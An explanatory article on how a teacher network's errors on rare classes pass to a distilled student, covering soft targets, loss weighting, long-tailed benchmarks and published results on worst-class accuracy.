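# How a teacher model's errors on rare classes pass to a distilled student, and whether adaptive loss weighting corrects them

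## What are distillation, soft targets and long-tailed data?

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger or better one, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly because a teacher may be too slow or too big to run on a phone or serve millions of users, while a student that copies it well can perform nearly as well with much less computation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. In one of the paper's first tests, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs.

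Real-world data are usually long-tailed, meaning that a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes have only a handful each. A teacher trained on such data tends to favour the common classes, and the student may pick up the same bias by imitating the teacher's outputs. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) reports cases where distillation raised a student's average accuracy but lowered its accuracy on its worst classes.

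### From scores to soft targets

Most of the models in this literature are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image and produces one score (a "logit") for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely classes get a larger share of the probability. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the model's answer, the class with the highest probability, stays the same.

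In ordinary training the target is a hard label, with probability 1 on the annotated class and 0 on all the others. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a target distribution $p$ and a model's distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

With a hard label, every term but one is zero, so the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

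The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, $p$. It differs from cross-entropy only by a quantity that depends on $p$ alone, which the student cannot change, so both penalties train the student in the same way. Distillation papers use either one.

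A soft target is the teacher's full probability distribution for one example. It includes the relative probabilities of the wrong classes, which a hard label omits. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being a carrot. They also removed every 3 from the digits they used for distillation, so the student's only information about 3s was the small probability the teacher gave that class for pictures of other digits. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and 98.6 per cent of them after they raised its built-in score for the class by a constant. It had learned to recognise a 3 from soft targets alone, and most of its errors on 3s occurred because that built-in score was too low.

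### The distillation loss

The standard loss adds a hard loss, which compares the student with the label, to a soft loss, which compares it with the teacher:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, q^{(1)}\big) \;+\; \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big)$$

In this formula, $y$ is the hard label, $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the student's, and the superscripts give the temperature. The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much the soft loss counts relative to the hard loss. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

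The soft loss is multiplied by $T^2$ so that changing the temperature does not also change how much the teacher counts. Without this factor, raising the temperature weakens the soft loss's effect on the student, because the scores are divided by $T$ and because the two flattened distributions are closer together. At high temperatures, the gradient of the soft loss with respect to the student's score $z_i$ for class $i$ is roughly $(z_i - v_i)/(C\,T^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's score and $C$ is the number of classes. Multiplying by $T^2$ cancels the $T^2$ in the denominator.

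Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and fox, and the image shows a dog. The teacher's scores are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's scores early in training are 2, 1 and 1.

| | dog | wolf | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Teacher, $T=2$ (the soft target) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, $T=1$ | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Student, $T=2$ | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

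The hard loss is $-\log 0.576 = 0.551$. The KL divergence between the two distributions at temperature 2 is 0.1294, and multiplying it by $T^2 = 4$ gives a soft loss of 0.517. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the total is 0.534. The two losses are about the same size here, and both push the score for dog up. The hard loss pushes the scores for wolf and fox down equally, since both have a target of zero, but the soft loss pushes fox down about six times as hard as wolf because the teacher gives wolf a higher probability than fox.

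Papers differ in which loss $\alpha$ multiplies. Lukasik and colleagues apply it to the soft loss, as above, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced Knowledge Distillation for Long-tailed Learning*, apply it to the hard loss. A value of 0.9 therefore puts most of the weight on the teacher's predictions in the first paper and on the labels in the second. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard loss, which makes sense if the teacher is reliable on every class.

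### How researchers make a dataset long-tailed

Most of the benchmarks began as balanced datasets, from which researchers threw images away. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, did this to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small colour photographs with 5,000 and 500 training images per class. They thinned the classes by an exponential rule and left the test sets alone. With the classes in order of size, the rule for the number of images in class $k$ is

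$$n_k = n_1\, \mu^{\,k-1}, \qquad \mu = \rho^{-1/(K-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the imbalance factor, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

For CIFAR-100-LT (the LT stands for long-tailed) at an imbalance factor of 100, $\mu = 100^{-1/99} \approx 0.9545$, so each class is about 4.5 per cent smaller than the one before. Class sizes start at 500, 477 and 455, reach 51 at the fiftieth class and end at 5. The dataset keeps 10,847 of the original 50,000 images. The twenty largest classes hold about 61 per cent of these, and the twenty smallest hold 153 images in total. Training uses small random batches, and Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, calculated that the smallest class is absent from about 94 per cent of batches of 128 images.

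CIFAR-10-LT at the same imbalance factor has $\mu = 100^{-1/9} \approx 0.599$ and class sizes of 5000, 2997, 1796, 1077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50, for a total of 12,406. It is a much easier test than CIFAR-100-LT despite the shared imbalance factor, because its rarest class has about as many images as the median class of CIFAR-100-LT.

Three larger datasets recur:

- ImageNet-LT, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, cut from the photograph collection ImageNet, has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, from 1,280 images down to 5, for an imbalance factor of 256.
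- Places-LT, from the same paper, covers 365 kinds of scene with 4,980 images down to 5, a factor of 996. Liu and colleagues gave its size as 184,500 images, but Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, count 62,500 for training.
- iNaturalist 2018 has 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species and a factor of 500, and its imbalance is natural.

The name ImageNet-LT refers to more than one dataset. Researchers still use the original version, with a factor of 256, as in *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026). But Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, gives the same name to datasets cut from ImageNet by an exponential rule with factors of only 5, 10 and 20. Even at a factor of 20, a rarest class that began with 1,300 images keeps about 65, too many to count as rare by the standards of Liu and colleagues. Kim's teacher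 at factor 20 gets 43.0 per cent on tail classes, while the plainly trained network of Zhang and colleagues gets 3.6 per cent on the rarest classes of the original. These two figures are not comparable despite the shared name, because the datasets, the networks and the definitions of the tail all differ.

### Four ways to count accuracy

Overall accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On a test set of 900 dogs and 100 foxes, a model that always answers "dog" has an overall accuracy of 90 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The standard long-tailed benchmarks test on the same number of images from each class, which makes the two measures identical.

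Tail-group accuracy is accuracy averaged over only the rare classes. Liu and colleagues set the common cut-offs, under which head ("many-shot") classes have more than 100 training images, medium classes have 20 to 100, and tail ("few-shot") classes have fewer than 20. Kim instead divides the classes of CIFAR-100-LT roughly into thirds, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) splits them into groups of 36, 35 and 29. In CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, no class has fewer than 20 images, so the common cut-offs would leave the tail group empty.

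Worst-class accuracy is a model's accuracy on its worst class, or its average accuracy over its worst 10 or 100 classes. The worst classes need not be the rarest. Du and Wu plotted the accuracy of every class in CIFAR-100-LT and found that some few-shot classes had higher accuracy than some many-shot classes.

The choice of measure can determine whether a method appears to work. Suppose a student has 40 per cent overall accuracy on the balanced test set of CIFAR-100-LT, and distillation adds one point to its accuracy on 99 classes but lowers the remaining class, a rare one, from 30 per cent to zero. Overall accuracy rises to 40.69 per cent, because the gains add 0.99 of a point and the lost class subtracts only 0.30. If the tail group has 30 classes, its average falls by 0.03 of a point, too small a change to notice. Of the three measures, only worst-class accuracy shows that the student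 now gets every image of one class wrong.

In Du and Wu's comparison on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, plain training gave 38.74 per cent accuracy overall and zero on the worst class. One method designed for long-tailed data reached 51.24 per cent overall and 5 per cent on its worst class.

Worst-class accuracy is a limited measure because it cannot fall below zero. On the original ImageNet-LT, Lukasik and colleagues found that accuracy on the ten worst classes was already zero without a teacher, so distillation could not lower it. They also reported accuracy on the 100 worst classes.

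### Better or worse than what?

Whether distillation helps or harms rare classes depends on the baseline. The distilled student's accuracy on a class can be compared with the teacher's, or with that of the same student network trained on the same data without a teacher. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Kim distilled a ResNet teacher into a small network, ShuffleNetV1, on a long-tailed version of TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) with an imbalance factor of 100. With the ordinary loss, the student reached 5.62 per cent accuracy on tail classes, well below the teacher's 9.53 but somewhat above the 4.71 that the same network reached without a teacher.

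Comparing the student with its teacher mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of size, since a smaller network might do worse on rare classes whatever it learned from. Comparing it with a student trained without a teacher comes closer to the practical question of whether to distil at all, but this is fair only if the two students' training is otherwise the same. When a distillation method also reweights the classes, part of its gain may come from the reweighting, so it should be compared with a no-teacher student that uses similar weights.

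In many of the experiments, the teacher and student have the same architecture, which is called self-distillation. The two baselines are then nearly the same, because the teacher is itself a student-sized network trained without a teacher. Zhang and colleagues used self-distillation in all their experiments, and Lukasik and colleagues used it in their main experiments on long-tailed data.

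## How do soft targets carry a teacher's bias into the student?

Training changes a student's scores by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the size and direction of the push on each score. Hinton and colleagues derived the gradient of the soft loss. At temperature 1, for class $i$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

or the student's probability for the class minus the teacher's. Training moves a score against its gradient, so the score rises if the teacher's probability is the higher of the two and falls if it is the lower. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula. At other temperatures, with the usual factor of $T^2$, the gradient is $T\,(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)})$, which works the same way. The hard loss has the gradient $q_i - y_i$, with the label in the teacher's place.

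### One update on a rare-class image

In this version of the dog, wolf and fox example, dog is a head class, fox is a tail class, and the image shows a fox. The teacher gives probabilities of 0.60 for dog, 0.10 for wolf and 0.30 for fox, while the student gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The soft-loss gradients are −0.20 for dog, +0.10 for wolf and +0.10 for fox, so the update raises the student's score for dog and lowers its score for fox. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero, and any excess that the teacher gives to a head class comes out of the other classes.

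The hard loss pushes the student in the opposite direction from the soft loss. *Distilling Virtual Examples for Long-tailed Recognition* (He, Wu and Wei, 2021) shows that at temperature 1 the two losses together have the same effect as a single blended target, $(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the soft loss. The table gives this target for the fox image, along with the student's probabilities after one step that moves each score by the full size of its gradient.

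| $\alpha$ | Blended target (dog / wolf / fox) | Student after one step (dog / wolf / fox) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.231 / 0.141 / 0.628 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.05 / 0.65 | 0.345 / 0.164 / 0.490 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 / 0.09 / 0.37 | 0.448 / 0.174 / 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.474 / 0.175 / 0.351 |

When the teacher's soft targets have a weight of $\alpha = 0.9$, the student learns to answer "dog" for a picture of a fox. The teacher gives dog a probability 0.30 higher than fox, so the combined target favors dog when $\alpha$ is above $1/(1 + 0.30) \approx 0.77$. As He and colleagues point out, the correct label always has the highest combined target when $\alpha$ is 0.5 or below, because the teacher's lead for a wrong class can never exceed 1.

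This is the simplest way for a teacher's error to reach a student, but it can't be the only one. Lukasik and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and the temperature to 0.9 in their ImageNet experiments, so the hard label should have dominated the training signal on almost every image. Distillation still lowered the student's accuracy on its worst classes.

### Differences between groups and within groups

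Kim (2025), in *Biased Teacher, Balanced Student*, split the KL loss by groups of classes to find where the bias enters, and Kim kept the split in the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. Let $P_g$ be the total probability that the teacher gives to group $g$ (head, medium or tail), and let $\tilde p_i = p_i / P_g$ be the share of that total that goes to class $i$. $Q_g$ and $\tilde q_i$ are the same quantities for the student. Each probability is then a product, $p_i = P_g\,\tilde p_i$, and the logarithm in the KL divergence separates into two:

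$$\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \log\frac{P_g}{Q_g} + \log\frac{\tilde p_i}{\tilde q_i}$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ and adding up over all classes gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{\sum_g P_g \log\frac{P_g}{Q_g}}_{\text{cross-group}} + \underbrace{\sum_g P_g\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_g\,\|\,\tilde q_g)}_{\text{within-group}}$$

The cross-group term compares the two models' group totals. The within-group terms compare how the models divide each total among its classes, and each term is weighted by the teacher's total $P_g$ for that group. The identity is exact for any grouping and any teacher, biased or not.

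Suppose each group has two classes and the image again shows a fox, which shares the tail group with lynx. Within each group, the teacher splits its probability 80 to 20 and the student splits its own 50 to 50, so the student makes the same mistake in all three groups.

| Group | Teacher's total | Student's total | Within-group divergence | Its share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.135 |
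| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.039 |
| Tail | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.019 |

The cross-group term adds 0.085, bringing the loss to 0.278. This term reaches zero only when the student's group totals match the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Kim identifies two faults. The first is that the student has to halve the probability it gives to the tail group, even though the picture shows a tail class. The second is that the loss weights the student's mistake among the head classes seven times as heavily as among the tail classes.

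The two faults can together cancel something the teacher got right. Suppose the teacher gives its 80 per cent share within the tail group to fox, and so correctly prefers fox to lynx. The within-group term pushes the student's fox score up with a force of $0.10 \times (0.80 - 0.50) = 0.03$, but the cross-group term pushes it down with a force of $0.50 \times (0.20 - 0.10) = 0.05$. The fox score therefore falls, though by less than the lynx score. Kim's correction evens out the group totals and gives the three within-group terms equal weight.

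### What do Kim's group totals measure?

To show that real teachers have this skew, Kim added up a teacher's probabilities for the head, medium and tail classes over a batch of images. The totals were 22.54, 20.76 and 20.70 on balanced CIFAR-100, and 27.88, 19.28 and 16.83 on a long-tailed version. Other batches in the same epoch (one pass through the training data) gave similar results. Apart from rounding, each set of totals adds up to 64, the batch size Kim reports for this dataset.

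The second triple, which Kim takes as evidence of the teacher's bias, comes from long-tailed training batches. These consist mostly of head-class images, so even a teacher that classified every image correctly would have a high head total. With Kim's class sizes and groups of 33, 34 and 33 classes, an average batch of 64 holds about 51 head, 11 medium and 2 tail images at an imbalance factor of 100, and about 38, 18 and 8 at a factor of 10. The hard labels have the same totals, so by this measure the soft targets lean towards the head much less than the labels do.

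Temperature probably explains why the teacher's totals are so much flatter. Kim's code uses a temperature of 4 on this dataset, though Kim doesn't say which temperature or imbalance factor produced the totals. If a teacher had no preference for any class, gave the correct class 23.5 per cent on every image and divided the rest equally among the other 99, its totals on an average batch at an imbalance factor of 100 would be 27.88, 19.31 and 16.80, almost exactly Kim's figures. The 23.5 per cent was chosen to match the head total, but the other two totals then agree to within 0.03. A teacher that gives the correct class 23.5 per cent at temperature 4 would give it 99.99 per cent at temperature 1, which is plausible for a large network on its own training images.

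The match is partly luck, since chance alone would move the head total of a single batch by about 0.7. A biased teacher could also produce these numbers, but they are weak evidence of bias because an unbiased teacher is enough to explain them. A better test would use equal numbers of images from every class, none of them from the teacher's training set.

He and colleagues treat a soft target as a set of "virtual examples", so a dog picture to which the teacher gives 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat counts as 0.7 of a dog and 0.3 of a cat. Over the whole training set of CIFAR-100-LT, at temperature 1, an ordinary teacher's virtual examples had almost the same distribution as the real ones. This happens because the last layer of a network usually adds a constant to each class's score. The gradient for that constant is the average over the training images of $q_i - y_i$, the predicted probability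 of the class minus its label. Training settles where this average is zero, so the model's probabilities for each class add up to the number of images in that class.

The same reasoning applies to distillation, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the labels. A student trained on soft targets alone settles where its predicted probabilities for each class, summed over the training examples, equal the teacher's. This holds even for a small student, since it needs only one adjustable constant per class. The first fault Kim describes is therefore real in the sense that the student copies the teacher's totals. But an ordinary teacher's totals on its own training set equal the class counts, which the student would have learned from the hard labels anyway.

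He and colleagues also tried a teacher trained on all 50,000 images of the balanced CIFAR-100. Its totals on the long-tailed images were flatter than the ordinary teacher's but still long-tailed, which confirms that the mix of images accounts for part of the skew.

The size of the second fault depends heavily on temperature. With Kim's measured totals, the average weight on differences among head classes is only 1.7 times the weight on differences among tail classes. For an ordinary teacher at temperature 1, the totals roughly equal the class counts. If they matched exactly at an imbalance factor of 100, the ratio would be more than 20.

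### Prior skew and missing knowledge

A teacher can underrate a fox for two different reasons. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the class prior $\pi_y$ multiplied by how likely such an image is within that class:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \pi_y\; p(x \mid y)$$

Suppose the training set has 500 dogs and 5 foxes, and one image would be 20 times as likely to show a fox as a dog if the two animals were equally common. A teacher that estimates this perfectly still gives fox odds of 20 to 100, or a probability of 17 per cent, because dogs are 100 times as common. This is prior skew. The estimate is correct for data with the same class proportions as the training set, and it becomes an error only when the test set is balanced. Adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the fox score removes the effect of the prior and raises the probability of fox to 95 per cent.

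A teacher may also have learned too little from its five fox images, so that it judges the same image to be five times as likely under dog as under fox. Removing the prior then still gives fox only 17 per cent. A larger constant would classify this image correctly, but it would also misclassify some dogs as foxes. If the teacher confuses fox with lynx and both have five images, no correction based on class sizes can help, because it shifts both scores by the same amount. These errors come from missing knowledge rather than the prior, a distinction that affects what reweighting can do and that a theorem discussed later makes precise.

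An experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows both faults. They distilled a digit classifier using only pictures of 7s and 8s, and the student misclassified 47.3 per cent of a test set containing all ten digits. Lowering the student's bias terms for 7 and 8 by 7.6 cut the error rate to 13.2 per cent, so most of the errors came from a skew that adjusting two numbers could correct. The remaining error rate was still far above the student's rate when trained on every digit, which was below 1 per cent.

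In long-tailed data, a skewed class prior alone can considerably reduce accuracy on a rare class. He et al. trained a classifier on 5,000 aeroplanes and 500 automobiles, and moved the same fraction of every aeroplane's label to "automobile". As they increased the fraction, accuracy on automobiles rose markedly and accuracy on aeroplanes hardly changed. Because the change was identical for every aeroplane, it carried no information about what automobiles look like, so the gain most likely came from reducing the skew.

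He and colleagues' comparison of three teachers on CIFAR-100-LT is harder to interpret. At temperature 1, the student reached 39.20 per cent accuracy with the ordinary teacher, 43.25 per cent with a teacher whose training loss allowed for class sizes, and 53.71 per cent with a teacher trained on the full balanced dataset. They link the rise to the flatter totals, but the third teacher was also trained on 500 pictures of every class, so it had much less missing knowledge.

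Larger-scale evidence comes from dataset distillation, a related technique that replaces a training set with a small number of synthetic images, soft-labeled by a trained model. In *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 rare and used separate models to create the images and to label them. Labels from a model trained on the imbalanced data were overconfident for head classes and underconfident for tail classes. These labels also reduced accuracy on tail classes more than images created with a model trained on the imbalanced data did.

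Jiang and colleagues then corrected the labels for prior skew by subtracting a multiple of the logarithm of the class prior from the labelling model's scores. On ImageNet-LT, with 50 synthetic images per class and a recent method called EDC, tail accuracy rose from 12.4 to 24.2 per cent and head accuracy fell from 55.5 to 51.3 per cent, so tail accuracy was still less than half of head accuracy. Missing knowledge may not explain all of the remaining gap, because they chose the strength of the correction to even out the model's confidence across classes, and a stronger correction might have narrowed the gap further.

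### How can errors pass if the teacher is right about its training images?

In the fox example, the teacher was wrong about an image in the student's training set. But the teacher has usually trained on the same images, and Lukasik and colleagues note that a large teacher will probably classify all of them correctly. They therefore looked for the teacher's errors on test images. They sorted the classes of CIFAR-100-LT into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and computed each group's average margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The average was negative in five of the ten groups, meaning that the teacher was often confidently wrong. But the student never trains on test images, so this result doesn't explain how the teacher's errors could reach it.

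Two results support the premise that teachers fit their training images of rare classes. On the CIFAR-100-LT training set, Lukasik and colleagues found that the teacher generally gave the correct label of a rare-class image a higher probability than the distilled student did. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) reports that an image classifier memorised an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but still did poorly on test images of the minority classes.

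Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain the gap for linear classifiers, the usual form of a network's last layer. In one simulation they used 10,000 examples with 4,000 features each, and 15 per cent of the examples belonged to the rare class. On new data, each class's scores followed a bell curve that lay partly on the wrong side of the boundary. On the training data, the same curve was cut off at a fixed distance on the correct side, and all the examples that would have fallen short had scores at exactly that distance. These included more than half of the rare class. With so many features, the classifier can move every training example to the correct side, but this does not help it classify new examples. The same pattern appeared in real data on cells, photographs and film reviews.

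A teacher can sometimes misclassify its own training images. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes "minority collapse", in which a network trained on severely imbalanced data can no longer tell its rare classes apart, even on the training examples. The overall training error remains very small because so few examples belong to those classes. Lukasik and colleagues stopped the teacher's training early in some of their ImageNet experiments, and a teacher trained this way can also be wrong about its training images. In both cases, the teacher's errors pass directly into the soft targets.

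At the other extreme, a teacher can fit its training set so closely that its soft targets are identical to the labels. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) analyzes such a teacher, which still becomes accurate on new inputs as the data grow. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training set, so it gains none of that accuracy, and its error does not shrink to zero however much data there is. By the same logic, it would not inherit the teacher's errors on new inputs.

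Something similar happens with recent models for tabular data, which read the training set each time they make predictions. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) found that such a teacher gave over 99.9 per cent probability to the correct class on examples it had just read. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, was about 0.001 on those examples, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 on examples it had not read.

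Most image teachers fall between these extremes. They give the correct class of a training image the highest probability, but the small probabilities of the other classes still vary, and raising the temperature magnifies them. Suppose a teacher's scores for a training picture of a fox are 12 for fox, 6 for dog and 2 for lynx. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.00005, and the soft loss is almost the same as the hard loss. At temperature 4 they are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The student now learns that a fox resembles a dog more than a lynx, but this may only reflect the teacher's bias toward a common class. A teacher can therefore pass on a bias even if it classifies every training image correctly, which might explain why distillation did harm on ImageNet with $\alpha$ at only 0.2.

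A student may learn a lot from such small probabilities, though how much is an open question. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a student trains on a teacher's soft labels for one part of the teacher's training set and is tested on the rest. The soft labels can leak what the teacher memorised about examples the student never saw.

A teacher's real errors show up in its soft targets when it labels images it did not train on. Jiang and colleagues found that the difference between a model's confidence on its original training images and its confidence on synthetic ones was largest for tail classes. To get soft targets for unseen examples, Tanna and colleagues divide the training data into five parts and have a teacher trained on four of them label the fifth. This restores the information in the soft targets, but it also passes on the teacher's weaknesses. On a dataset of internet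 advertisements, their teacher scored 0.972 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks examples, slightly below the 0.978 of a standard method without a teacher. The distilled student scored lower still, at 0.950.

Lukasik and colleagues found that a distilled student did badly on mostly the same classes as its teacher, and concluded that the teacher's misplaced confidence had largely passed to the student. But the two networks had the same architecture and learned from the same few images of each rare class, so the student would probably have struggled with many of those classes even without a teacher.

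## Does ordinary distillation make students worse on rare classes?

Distillation with the ordinary loss can make a student less accurate on rare classes, but it often makes the student more accurate on them. The baseline throughout this section is the same network trained on the same data without a teacher. In most published comparisons, distillation raises the student's average accuracy, but rare classes usually gain less than common ones and sometimes lose accuracy.

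### The hardest classes of ImageNet

Lukasik and colleagues began with the full ImageNet rather than a long-tailed dataset. Their models were ResNets, image classifiers named for their number of layers. The table shows how many percentage points each student's accuracy changed when it learned from a teacher.

| Teacher | Student | All classes | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
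| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

Average accuracy changed by less than half a point in every teacher-student pair, but accuracy on the ten worst classes always fell. In self-distillation, smaller networks lost more. When one ResNet-34 taught another, distillation lowered the combined accuracy of the k worst classes for every k up to 40. For larger k, gains on other classes outweighed the losses.

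ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so ten classes have 500, and the losses in the table are small, from about 2 images to 19. Each model also has its own ten worst classes, so the comparison doesn't track particular classes between models. The best evidence for the effect is that all six pairs show a loss, although the three ResNet-18 students presumably share one baseline. The size of the loss is less certain. Training of the table's ResNet-50 teacher was stopped early, and when Lukasik and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fully trained one, the loss was 1.62 points instead of 0.43.

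Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, 2022) also distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Accuracy on the 50 worst classes fell from 28.08 to 24.43 per cent. But overall accuracy also fell, from 70.82 to 67.74 per cent, so these students were worse in general and had not gained accuracy on easy classes at the expense of hard ones. On TinyImageNet, accuracy on the single worst class fell from 10.77 to 4.21 per cent while overall accuracy rose by a point. The test set had only 25 images per class, so the drop on the worst class amounts to fewer than two images.

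### Does it matter that a class is rare?

Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so the ten worst classes are hard rather than rare. To test whether rarity matters, Lukasik and colleagues ran self-distillation on balanced datasets and on long-tailed versions of them. They used long-tailed CIFAR datasets with an imbalance factor of 100 and the original ImageNet-LT.

| Dataset | Measure | No teacher (%) | Distilled (%) | Change in overall accuracy |
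|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Worst class | 85.97 | 86.87 | +0.55 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Worst class | 60.33 | 64.73 | +1.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten worst classes | 52.12 | 54.65 | +1.93 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Ten worst classes | 2.33 | 0.87 | +2.17 |
| ImageNet-LT | 100 worst classes | 1.39 | 1.10 | +0.57 |

On CIFAR-100, the most informative case, distillation raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by two and a half points when the data were balanced. With long-tailed data, it cut their accuracy by more than half, from about 23 correct answers out of 1,000 images to about 9, even though overall accuracy rose by about as much as with balanced data. (One table in the paper lists this drop of 1.46 points as a worst-class result, but the single worst class had zero accuracy with or without a teacher.) Lukasik and colleagues also measured accuracy on the ten classes with the fewest training images,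 and distillation lowered it by about two points.

CIFAR-10-LT has the same imbalance factor as CIFAR-100-LT, yet its worst class gained 4.4 points. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that rarity alone does not predict harm, because a class may be learnable from a few examples. The class sizes fit this explanation. The rarest class of CIFAR-10-LT has 50 images and must be distinguished from only nine other classes, while the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT has 5 images and must be distinguished from 99. A student that gets 60 per cent of a class right has learned something about it that a teacher can refine, while a student that gets 2 per cent right has learned very little.

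### An example from census data

Lukasik and colleagues also tried distillation on UCI Adult, a set of about 48,000 census records used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. About 24 per cent of the people do. The teacher was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree. Distillation raised the student's balanced accuracy from 76.2 to 79.3 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent for the teacher.

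They report this experiment as evidence of harm to small groups. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian and Pacific Islander men and by 2.4 points for Black women, but each figure covers only one of the two income labels. The 5.9-point fall was for low-income men, and accuracy for high-income men of the same group rose by 19.6 points. The 2.4-point fall was for high-income Black women, and accuracy for low-income Black women fell by only 0.1 points. Across all 20 combinations of race, sex and income, accuracy fell in 7, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall, 66.7 points for high-income Native American women, probably comes from two people in a group of three.

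When the results are divided by income alone, accuracy rose 7.4 points on the rarer label and fell 1.2 points on the common one, so distillation helped the rare class here. This pattern would be expected if the distilled tree simply predicted high incomes more often, which would raise accuracy for high earners in most groups and lower it for many low earners. The experiment shows that an average can hide losses for particular groups, but it does not support the idea that the losses fall on the rarer class.

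### The same experiment with opposite results

Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-LT experiment in 2022 and found the opposite effect on the worst class. Two of them, Michal Lukasik and Aditya Krishna Menon, had also worked on the 2021 paper, and the designs were similar, with a ResNet-56 as both teacher and student and an imbalance factor of 100. In the 2021 paper, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class from 60.33 to 64.73 per cent. In the 2022 paper, distillation lowered it from 57.26 to 36.67 per cent, and balanced accuracy fell from 76.27 to 69.5 per cent.

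The lack of hard labels in the second experiment doesn't seem to explain this. The student there learned only from the teacher's outputs, but the CIFAR students in the first experiment had no hard labels either. Temperature is not an obvious explanation, since Wang and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-class accuracy on a validation set.

The teacher is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues trained ten students from the same teacher, and the results had a standard error of only 0.28 points. That standard error does not measure how much results vary between teachers. In an appendix, they trained ten teachers and gave each student a different one. Worst-class accuracy then averaged 60.12 per cent, almost three points above the baseline, and balanced accuracy rose to 77.39 per cent. Both changes are in line with the earlier paper.

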